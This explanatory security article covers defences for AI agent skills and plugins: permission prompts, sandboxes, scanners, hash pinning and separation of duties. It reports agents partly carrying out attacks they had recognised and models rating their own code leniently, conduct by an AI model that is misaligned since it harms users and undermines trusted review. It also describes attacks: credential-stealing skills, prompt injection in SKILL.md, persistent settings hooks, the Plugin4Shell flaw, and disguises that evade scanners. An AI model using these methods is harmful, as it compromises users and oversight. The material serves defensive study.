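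Users can't make an informed decision if a permission prompt doesn't show what the code will do. A volunteer considered a prompt that would unlock one named script page for five minutes. It would not show the code about to be saved, so a malicious script could replace that code after the user approved the prompt. Agents' prompts have the same weakness when they show only the command to be run. "Run fill_form.py?" looks reasonable to a user who wants a form filled in, but the script can also read her private keys.

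The code that needs permission must also have no access to the permission prompt. Volunteers proposed a special page for editing sitewide scripts that would load no user scripts, or a separate web address for that page so that the browser would stop scripts on the main site from reading it. The equivalent for an agent is a prompt that shows the tool's name and exact arguments. A summary written by the model is less reliable because a skill's instructions may have influenced it.

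Finally, no code from the component may run before the user has answered the permission prompt. MediaWiki breaks this rule in a small way by running users' changes to their own script pages during a preview, before they have decided to save them. Claude Code also breaks it when it runs a project's hooks in a non-interactive session without showing a dialog. A user who wants to examine a stranger's project should therefore open it first in a container without credentials or network access, where code that runs too early has little to steal.

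Too many prompts weaken these safeguards, because people may start to approve them unread. In the Wikimedia dispute, one editor who only wanted to copy a script's code found it quicker to open the page in a private browser window, where they were not logged in, than to answer the login prompt. A steward warned that people would choose simpler passwords if they had to enter them several times a day, and another participant said they would give up two-factor authentication if they had to enter a code every day. A developer said that people who type their password all the time become easier to fool with a fake form.

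Prompts are less annoying when they are better timed. The stopgap required a login when someone opened a sitewide script for editing, although opening it changes nothing. If the unlocked period ended mid-edit, MediaWiki refused to save the page and offered no way to log in from there, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Site JS editing experience when timeout happens mid-edit is poor*. Users could recover by reloading the error page and confirming that they wanted to resubmit the edit, but few would guess this. Staff agreed that the software should require the login only at publication and keep the unsaved text. One volunteer suggested putting a padlock on the button so that users would expect the prompt.

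A sandbox removes the need for many permission prompts. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fill in a set of forms, and 38 of them only read or write files inside a container. The container prevents those steps from doing harm elsewhere, so the software can run them without asking. It has to ask about the other two, which send the forms to an outside address. The user reads two requests instead of 40 and is more likely to notice a wrong address. How many prompts this avoids depends on how often the work has to leave the container.

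### Choosing a method for each right

The developer with the PDF skill could use all three methods, because her agent's rights differ in how often it needs them and in how well she can judge their use.

Publishing code belongs in a separate account because she releases a package perhaps once a month, and a malicious release would harm everyone who installs it. The agent prepares the release under its own account, which cannot publish, and she publishes from an administrative account where no skills run. This takes her a few minutes a month. If she released code several times a day, she would be tempted to leave the administrative account open, which would remove much of the protection.

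Temporary elevation suits work that comes in bursts, such as an hour of changes to a website's settings. She unlocks the one right she needs, makes the changes and lets the right expire. Until it expires, any skill running under the same login can use it too, so she should not try out new skills during that hour. The interruptions would become too disruptive if the work were spread over the whole day, as it is for the stewards.

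Prompts work best for rare actions that the user can check at a glance, such as sending a finished form to a known address. They require attention, which runs out quickly, and they protect her poorly against a script whose effects the request doesn't show. For those scripts, she has to rely on the container or on somebody having read the code before she installed it.

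## Review before installation, and whether the reviewed code is what runs

A review is a claim about one version of a component at one time. If someone reads the PDF skill on Monday and finds nothing wrong, the claim covers the files as they were that day. The review protects the developer only if the reviewer saw everything the skill would run and judged it correctly, and if the same content later runs on her computer.

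Review before installation can fail in three independent ways. A skill may include an instruction to install another program, which the reviewer never opened. The reviewer may notice the line that opens the private keys but assume it belongs to a signing feature. Or the author may replace a file such as fill_form.py after the review. Reading more carefully helps only with the second problem.

People also cannot read every skill submitted. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily submissions to the major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. At ten minutes each, 500 skills would take about 83 hours a day to read, so automated scanners do much of the reviewing.

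### How common malicious components are

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They called a skill malicious if it did something such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and if its code or text pointed to intentional abuse rather than a mistake. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

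1. Software searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and a language model looked for manipulative text. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in a closed container with fake credentials and a limit of 60 seconds. Of the 4,287, 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as an undocumented connection.
3. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157.

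That is 0.16 percent of the collection, or about one skill in 627. Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound. They checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed because the harm took several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, they missed about 78 malicious skills, and the rate rises to 0.24 percent. Another 93 percent of the sample contained triggers that did not go off within the 60 seconds, which creates a much larger uncertainty. If even a tenth of such skills among all the unconfirmed candidates are harmful, the number of malicious skills would be more than three times the confirmed total. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

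The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation, but they are weak evidence because a registry loses little by removing a reported skill.

A single attacker published 54 percent of the confirmed skills, using a template to imitate well-known brands. Those 85 skills more than doubled the rate, which would otherwise have been 0.07 percent.

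Other published rates are up to 160 times higher, mainly because they count different things. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the security company Snyk found at least one critical issue, such as a password carelessly left in the files, in 13.4 percent of the skills it examined. According to Guo and colleagues, Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub.

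| What was counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| A potentially risky pattern (an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues) | 26.1% |
| At least one critical issue (Snyk) | 13.4% |
| A critical rating from Cisco's scanner | 10.7% |
| A suspicious or malicious verdict (Pandey and colleagues) | 5.4% |
| A match with a suspicious pattern (Liu and colleagues) | 4.4% |
| A confirmed malicious payload (Snyk) | 1.9% |
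| Confirmed malicious behaviour (Liu and colleagues) | 0.16% |

Snyk and Cisco have a commercial interest in high figures because they sell security products. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but a reader should check whether the figures cover malicious skills or merely risky ones, many of which are harmless skills with more permissions than they need.

The date of the sample also matters, because attackers publish skills in bursts. Help Net Security reports that the ClawHavoc campaign, which spread a password-stealing program, included more than 300 skills on one marketplace. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, cite a March 2026 count by Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of ClawHub at the time. Guo and colleagues cite a third company's count of 1,184 malicious skills in an unnamed coordinated campaign on ClawHub. The counts may differ because the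 companies looked on different days or grouped the skills differently. ClawHub later grew to more than 64,000 skills, and 800 malicious ones would then be about 1.25 percent.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, and 569 of them came from two accounts. Removing those accounts early would have stopped most of the known attacks, although an attacker can open new accounts.

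The evidence is thinner for tool servers. Between July and October 2026, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 components, including skills, tool servers and ordinary code packages from the npm and PyPI registries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 percent of the tool servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16 percent ran code during installation or loading. Of the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, none ran code during installation or loading, and 44 percent contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

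These figures are mostly shares of the components Ox had flagged, so they describe how suspicious components work, not how common they are. If Ox flagged 100 of 10,000 tool servers, for example, 22 percent would be 22 servers, or 0.22 percent of the total. The figures show that a reviewer who looks only for malicious code will miss many attacks on agents. Liu and colleagues' findings agree with this, since 84 percent of the harmful elements in their 157 skills were in SKILL.md rather than in separate scripts or settings files.

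### What scanners find and what they flag by mistake

Guo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, and the researchers included only generated skills whose harmful behaviour appeared when an agent ran them in a container. The other malicious skills were the 703 real ones from ClawHub and 27 samples from the scanners' own test collections.

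A scanner's usefulness depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of a registry's skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and f the share of harmless skills that it also flags. The share of flagged skills that are really malicious is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The table gives the benchmark's r and f for five of the configurations. The last column applies the formula with p = 0.16 percent, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed.

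| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious share of all flagged skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

In a registry of 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, Sentry's scanner would find about 154 of the malicious skills and also flag about 23,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to examine roughly 150 flagged skills to find each malicious one. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, would flag about 100 harmless skills but miss 123 of the 157 malicious ones.

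These numbers are rough because the harmless skills in the benchmark were the most downloaded on ClawHub, and less popular skills may trigger more or fewer false alarms. Still, there would have to be far fewer false alarms before a registry could block every skill that Sentry's scanner flags.

The share of malicious skills a scanner flags means little without its false-alarm rate. Guo and colleagues also tested tools made for other purposes, and one of these, a prompt-injection detector called Attention Tracker, flagged all the malicious skills and all 4,000 harmless ones.

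Testing only on real attacks can also mislead. VirusTotal flagged 87.9 percent of the 703 skills from ClawHub, far above its 21.6 percent on the whole benchmark. Most of these skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal flagged 99.3 percent of those but only 9.1 percent of the skills that stole credentials. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 74 percent of the ClawHub skills, which was lower than its rate on the whole benchmark. A buyer who compared the two on recent campaigns would choose VirusTotal and have little protection when attackers changed their method.

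Most scanners detect malicious code more reliably than attacks written as text. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 99.2 percent of the skills with malicious code, but only 74.8 percent of those that relied on prompt injection. Guo and colleagues explain that the same action can be legitimate in one skill and an attack in another. For instance, a skill that deploys a website has to read an access token, while a calculator does not. The scanner therefore has to determine whether the action fits the advertised task, and text often contains no program or address that it could recognise as harmful.

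In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that doesn't use a language model. It scores a skill by features such as dangerous commands, unusual data and paths along which a password could leave the computer. They built 266 malicious skills, mostly by adding attacks to real ones, and the scanner flagged 62 percent of them. It flagged 26 of the 28 skills that sent data out and none of the 11 that destroyed files. The destructive skills used ordinary commands for deleting folders, which also appear in legitimate cleanup scripts.

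Chen and colleagues then ran the program on the instructions of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414, or 1.75 percent. They read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences, which have to contain suspicious commands to work. The scan left out the skills' scripts, so it cannot show how many of the skills were malicious.

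The program handles more than 100 skills a second, while a language model reviews about one. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest running the program first and passing only skills that score above a threshold to a model. This saves money, but an attack that scores too low, such as one that deletes a folder, never reaches the model. A registry could lower the threshold, but the model would then have more skills to review.

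A smaller model can reduce that price. SKILLLITE collects evidence of sensitive actions with ordinary software, then uses a small language model, which a company can run on its own computers, to judge whether the actions fit the skill's purpose. Ou and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench. F1 combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and a perfect scanner scores 1. On a benchmark built from the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, the score was 0.807. SKILLLITE took 19 to 29 seconds per skill.

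The agent sometimes notices an attack. Chen and colleagues had two models run malicious skills in a container that held fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the threat in 69 percent of the attacks carried out through code and leaked the credentials in 1 of 150 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 30 percent of such attacks and leaked the credentials in 12 of 236 runs. The two models did not get identical sets of skills, so the comparison is approximate, and newer models may do better. A model that recognised a threat sometimes carried out part of the attack anyway, so a user should not count the agent as a reviewer.

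### Disguised skills and tests that run them

An attacker can test a skill against public scanners and change it until it passes. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology measured how well this works with 1,613 real malicious skills. According to Help Net Security, one form of disguise got past every scanner in the test more than 90 percent of the time, and the skills still did the same harm. Another form cut the detection rate of the best scanner that doesn't use a language model from about 99 percent to about 10 percent. The 99 percent isn't a fair measure of that scanner's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen skills that some detector already flagged, but the drop is still strong evidence that a clean scan gives little assurance against an attacker who prepares for it.

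The same researchers built SkillDetonate, a detector described in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026). An ordinary agent carries out a skill in a sandbox while the detector records file, program and network activity. The detector marks sensitive data when the skill reads it and tracks that data, even through the agent's own text, to check whether it leaves. It also has the agent carry out instructions that appear only during the run, because they are part of the skill's behavior even though no file contained them beforehand.

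SkillDetonate caught 97 percent of the attacks in an artificial benchmark and 87 percent of real malicious skills, and disguise made little difference. It wrongly flagged about 2 percent of harmless skills. If 0.16 percent of skills are malicious and it catches 87 percent of them, about 6.5 percent of its alarms would be correct by the formula above. That is almost ten times the share for Sentry's scanner, but a person would still have to examine about 15 flagged skills for each malicious one.

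The detector missed real harmful skills mainly because it cannot detect a harmful step that the agent does not take during the test. The paper's test agent used a DeepSeek model, and a user's agent with another model might take a step that the test agent skipped. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, so testing all 98,380 skills one after another would take about 171 days. A registry could run many tests in parallel, and a company that installs a few skills a month would hardly notice the delay.

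### What can change after approval

A skill can stay unchanged after review and still lead to the installation of code the reviewer never saw. Of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 included instructions for the user or agent to first install a supposedly necessary program. The harmful code was in that program rather than in the skill's folder. A reviewer who inspected the program could have found the code, but whoever controlled the download could have supplied a harmless program during the review and a malicious one later.

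The same applies to documentation that an agent reads while it works. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who used a beacon, a small program that reports back to them, to record what had started each installation of a package. They traced installations to several coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents accept a software maker's documentation as true and that the people supervising them don't question it either. If a reviewed skill sends the agent to a web page for setup instructions, whoever controls that page can change what the agent installs without editing the skill.

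A skill can also change settings outside its own folder. Guo and colleagues found one, called project-init, that added a hook to Claude Code's settings. At the start of every later session, the hook fetched and ran code from the attacker's server, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would not remove the hook, and the attacker could change the code at any time.

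Updates can replace the reviewed files. The security company AIR tested this with its own plugin, which spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). An attacker could have published the same plugin, waited until people relied on it, and then sent them malicious code in an update.

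The original author may also lose control of a component. AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. Both figures are AIR's own, and AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter against such attacks. One developer may run several agents, so the number of people exposed may be lower than 134,000.

Users cannot check the code on a remote tool server. Ox Security reports that 67 percent of tool servers ran on computers under the publisher's control. The publisher can change such a server between two requests. An agent's software could store the tool descriptions and warn the user when they change. This would catch a new malicious instruction in a description, but not a tool that starts copying the user's data while its description stays the same.

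### Pinning and the Plugin4Shell flaw

Pinning fixes an installed component to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns any content into a short string, and changing a single character of the content produces a different string. Suppose the reviewer approves content c and publishes h = H(c). When the agent later receives content c′, it should run c′ only if

H(c′) = h.

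It is practically impossible to write a malicious skill with the same hash as an approved one. The agent can therefore download the files from anyone, including an attacker, as long as it checks their hash against the approved hash before running them.

Plugin marketplaces pin plugins to a commit, a saved snapshot of the code in the version-control program Git. A 40-character hash identifies each commit. In September 2026 AIR disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI asked Git for the pinned commit but did not check which code they received (*Plugin4Shell*). Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the approved version. In terms of the formula, the agents had h but never compared it with the hash of c′.

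The attack required no action from the user, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version and moved the pin, the agent could fetch the attacker's code for a plugin that was already installed. People who had installed only reviewed plugins from a marketplace they trusted were also at risk.

To fix the flaw, the agent needs only one more line that checks which commit it received and stops if that differs from the pin (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks on all four agents, and told the makers in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. When AIR published the flaw on 17 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had decided not to fix the Gemini CLI because it is retiring the program, and it advised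 users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

GitHub disputed how far the flaw reaches. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub said its site blocks the misleading names on which the attack depends. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. These statements can both be true, which suggests that Copilot users could use only plugins stored on GitHub as a temporary measure. This may not help users of the Gemini CLI, where a different error has the same effect. AIR argues that no marketplace can guarantee protection by itself, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

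The figure of millions of affected agents in AIR's title measures exposure, since an attacker would still have needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR's count of 925 hijacked skills suggests that attackers can get such control, though this count comes from the same company.

Even a correct hash check protects only against changes made after the hash was recorded. Ox Security found that 82 percent of malicious tool servers were malicious in the first version it observed. Pinning one of those versions would keep the malicious code in place. Pinning would have helped with the other 18 percent if someone had pinned an earlier, clean version. A pin also covers only the hashed files, not a web page, a remote server or a program that the component downloads when it runs.

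A pinned component also keeps its security holes after the author fixes them, until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin. Automatic updates bring fixes sooner but can bring an attack just as fast. Waiting a week for a review adds little risk for a skill that works on a few local files. For a tool server that receives requests from the internet, a known hole may be the greater danger, so its owner should review updates as soon as they appear. The reviewer can start from the differences between the two versions, which are usually much shorter than the whole component, but a small change can make old code dangerous, for example by giving it a new address to contact.

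### Rights to withhold after a component has passed

A PDF skill that has passed a scan, a human review and a hash check should still run in a container that holds only one form and has no network connection, so that the developer loses at most that form if the review was mistaken.

Restricting network access protects against more of these failures than any other limit on a skill's scripts. It stops a script from sending data to its author, fetching a program that the reviewer never saw, or loading new instructions. The developer should apply the same limit to the agent while the skill is loaded, because the agent could otherwise follow instructions in SKILL.md to download what the script cannot.

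No component should have write access to its own installed files or to the agent's settings. A skill with read-only files cannot replace the code the agent checked at installation, and read-only settings would have prevented project-init from adding its hook. An installer needs to change both, so it should run separately and show the user what it will add.

Scanners also miss harm that needs no network connection, such as the destructive skills in the test by Chen and colleagues. A skill that tidies a project must be able to delete files, but it can work on a copy of the folder, which the developer can compare with the original before replacing anything.

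Asking the developer for approval again when an update requests more rights would not stop a malicious update that requests no new rights. Such an update to the PDF skill would still run in the same closed container.

Review matters more for a skill that deploys a website, because the skill needs both a token and a network connection, and limiting its rights cannot remove the danger of having both. The developer should have someone read the scripts and instructions, then pin the reviewed version and give the skill a token that works for only one website and expires after an hour.

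## Separation of duties in writing, approving and releasing code

If the developer alone reviews the website skill, pins the approved version and issues its token, one misreading or one hostile script in her session can put bad code on her website. Separation of duties requires a second person or account to handle at least one of these steps.

### The rule and where it comes from

Bookkeepers separated duties long before there were computers. Clark and Wilson brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that companies worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error, which they prevent partly by having a different person do each part of an operation. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth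 authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented company for goods that never arrive.

Clark and Wilson's basic rule for software is that anyone who may create or certify a program for changing a company's records may not run it on the real records. Introducing a new way of changing the records therefore takes at least two people. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees can conspire, and suggested choosing the people for a task at random to make this harder.

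AC-5, the separation-of-duties control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access rights to match. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but gives the example that people who administer access rights should not also administer the audit logs. A separate entry, AC-3(2), covers two-person approval, in which a second person must confirm an action before it takes effect. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers, and does not expect two approvals where public safety requires an immediate response.

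### Least privilege, two keys and confirming twice

Least privilege limits an account to the rights its task requires. Separation of duties also considers whether one account can safely hold those rights together. Suppose a small firm employs a developer to write and publish code packages. Her job requires both rights, so least privilege allows them, but together they let her publish a malicious package alone. Separation of duties would assign either writing or publishing to somebody else.

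Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include a similar one, separation of privilege. It states that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can keep the keys. Separation of duties requires the keys to be kept separately in this way. Two-factor authentication follows separation of privilege, but the same person usually holds both the password and the phone, so it does not restrain the account's owner or a script running in her session.

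Asking one person to confirm twice achieves even less. A second dialog or re-authentication can catch a slip, such as clicking the wrong button. But if the developer wrongly believes that the PDF skill is harmless, she will approve it again for the same reason. Giving her a second account doesn't help, because she will still hold that belief when she uses it.

### Static and dynamic rules

Under a static rule, nobody may hold both roles. If W is the set of accounts that may write code and V the set that may approve it, the rule is

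W ∩ V = ∅.

Under a dynamic rule, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same item. For every version x of the code,

contributors(x) ∩ approvers(x) = ∅,

where the contributors are all those who changed anything in that version.

In a team of four, a static rule might allow two people to write code and the other two to approve it. A dynamic rule lets all four write, and any of the other three can approve a change. But the dynamic rule depends on an accurate record of who did what. The record will be wrong if an agent works under a developer's account, because the two appear as one contributor, and it may be wrong if a developer has a second account and appears as two people.

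Nash and Poland described a dynamic rule from commercial practice that the mechanisms in TCSEC, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, could not implement alone. An ordinary access list records who may do something, but enforcing a dynamic rule also requires a record of who has already done it. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible policy with separation of duties but met neither TCSEC nor Clark and Wilson's rules. A buyer should therefore test whether a product lets one person complete every step, whichever formal model it follows.

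For a team of programmers, a dynamic rule is usually the better choice because it wastes less of their skill. An agent that writes code should be under a static rule and never have the right to approve code, because it may run in many sessions at once, and an instruction planted in one could make it approve code written in another.

### The steps in a component's life

Suppose a company wants to use the PDF skill. An employee adapts the stranger's files, and a reviewer approves one exact version. Someone releases that version to the company's internal catalogue, someone installs it on the agents' machines, and an administrator grants it rights. Later an auditor reads the log of what these people and the skill did.

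Some of these roles are dangerous in combination:

| Roles held by one account | What the account could do alone |
|---|---|
| Writing and approving | Add code that steals keys and mark the skill as safe |
| Writing and releasing unapproved versions | Send every agent an update that nobody has read |
| Installing and granting rights | Install a stranger's skill and give it access to the private keys |
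| Writing and changing the approval rules | Switch off review, add the code and switch review on again |
| Any of these and editing the log | Remove the evidence afterwards |

One account can safely combine other roles. The employee who adapted the skill may also release it if the release program accepts only files whose hash matches that of an approved version. The reviewer may also install the skill, since installing an approved version does not change it.

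A firm with two employees can therefore cover all six steps. One employee writes the code, the other approves it and grants rights, and a program releases and installs the approved files. The log goes to an outside service where neither employee can delete entries, and each checks the other's actions. Changing the release program's rules or the log's settings also needs two approvals, because otherwise one employee could remove the separation.

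### Two-person review in SLSA

SLSA is an open specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from author to user. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a Source Track on how organisations write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). The track has four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a lasting history with evidence of who made each change, and Level 3 requires the organisation to enforce its own technical rules continuously. Level 4 adds two-person review.

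At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two trusted persons to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch, a line of development to which the organisation applies such rules. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If the person who uploads the change is trusted, they can count as one of the two. Otherwise, two trusted persons must review it.

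Approval applies only to the final version, so someone must also review any line the author adds after the first review. Approval for one project or branch does not carry over to another. The system must also show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do.

*REQUIREMENTS MAPPING* describes a tool that checks whether a GitHub project's settings meet these requirements. Changes must arrive as pull requests, proposals that others can inspect before they take effect. Each pull request needs at least one approval and a review by the designated owners of the affected code. GitHub must discard old approvals when someone adds new code, and someone must approve the most recent addition. One approval normally involves two people because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

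This way of counting can fail when an agent writes the code. Suppose a developer tells her agent to change a release script, the agent opens a pull request under its own account, and she approves it. This satisfies GitHub's settings because the author and approver have different accounts, but the only human who agreed to the change is the one who asked for it. An agent isn't a trusted person under SLSA's definition, so a second human has to approve. The company should require two human approvals for pull requests from agents' accounts. If the agent uses the developer's account instead, one colleague's approval formally meets the rule, even if the developer never read the code uploaded under her name.

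SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from review. A trusted robot is an automated program whose identity and code no one person can influence alone, such as Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating a project's third-party code. An agent that loads community skills or reads web pages should not get this exemption, because a stranger can influence its behaviour with a planted instruction without changing its code.

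Level 4 also doesn't cover code added before the project adopted it. A hostile script that had been in the project for two years, like the one on Russian Wikipedia, could stay there without any review. If the organisation suspends the rule, even briefly, it has to restart its Level 4 claim from a new version, which makes it harder to switch off review for a single change without anyone noticing.

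### When two approvers fail together

A second approver helps less when both approvers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each approver accepts 1 in 100 malicious changes (p = 0.01). If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both accept the same malicious change is p² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a share b of each approver's failures has a cause common to both, such as a misleading description that both believe. The probability that both fail is then approximately

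bp + ((1 − b)p)².

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers cases where the approvers fail for separate reasons. With b = 0.2, the result is 0.002 + 0.000064, or about 0.0021. That is about 20 times worse than with independent failures, but still almost five times better than with a single approver.

Even a small shared part, b = 0.01, makes the risk about twice the independent figure. Adding approvers of the same kind hardly helps, because the common cause affects them all. With b = 0.2, a third approver would lower the probability only from 0.00206 to 0.00200. Halving either the approvers' error rate or the shared part would cut the probability roughly in half.

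These values are illustrative and assume that malicious changes arrive at random. An attacker who knows which model reviews the code can test versions of a change against a copy of that model until one passes, as attackers can with public scanners. The company's copies will then probably accept that version too, so b is close to 1 for this attack, even if the copies rarely make the same accidental mistakes.

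### Errors that language models share

Most measurements of shared errors between models come from exam questions, forecasts and programming tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how often two models would approve the same malicious change.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33 percent. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different developers. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on this leaderboard and 7 on another, after controlling for accuracy and other features.

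The 60 percent figure suggests that models acquire the same misconceptions, but it is not an estimate of b because it leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong. Studies of numerical answers also find correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67, by robust measures, for 15 small models estimating quantities, with no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

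Majority voting cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

Such a lone dissenter can be more useful at the approval stage, because a company can let any single refusal stop a change until a person has looked at it. However, adding reviewers under this rule also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 percent of harmless changes, independently of the others, two reviewers hold up 19 percent of harmless changes and 15 reviewers hold up 79 percent.

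Programming tasks are closer to the work of a code reviewer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and combined their programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from more than one model achieved 44 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have brought, compared with 24 percent when all five came from one model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, which is a reason to doubt that a company can get two independent approvers from one model by giving the second copy different instructions. The failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what a program must accept.

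In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programmers' versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues used coding agents instead and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, and this mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages.

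Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Two copies of one model should therefore count as one approver. A model from another developer catches some more mistakes, and the evidence supports using one as an extra check but not as a replacement for the second person. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 1986 experiment showed, and a misleading summary may deceive both human reviewers if they rely on it. The second reviewer should read the change itself before seeing the first reviewer's opinion.

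### A model as author and reviewer

Many developers have an agent check code that the same model wrote. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this by having models review the security of 89 programs, each written by the model reviewing it and proved vulnerable by a logic solver. The models recognised 70 of the vulnerabilities and missed 19, or 21.3 percent. Self-review is worth running, but this error rate is far above the 1 percent in the calculation. The test did not compare the model that wrote the code with other reviewers, so it cannot show how many of the misses came from a blind spot that affected both writing and review.

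Some evidence suggests that models also favour their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), they rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that the reviewer's overall strictness mattered more when three agents scored research papers. Of the three, Codex gave every agent's papers the lowest scores and Kimi Code gave them the highest. A company that replaces a strict reviewer with a lenient one from another developer could therefore end up with weaker review.

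Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did clearly better than the same-model pair, but not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's strongest model, so the second model may just have been a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the model that wrote the material. The percentages are tentative because Song excluded one run whose records might not have been genuine model output, and the remaining same-model records include no raw output.

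It can also matter which model writes the code and which reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewers could not run the code.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
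| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs considerably but raised the cost per task from 19 to 44 cents. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the reviewed versions solved 3 problems that Claude's drafts had failed, but failed 13 that the drafts had solved. Results may differ for other models, but these contradict the advice to always use a different model as the reviewer.

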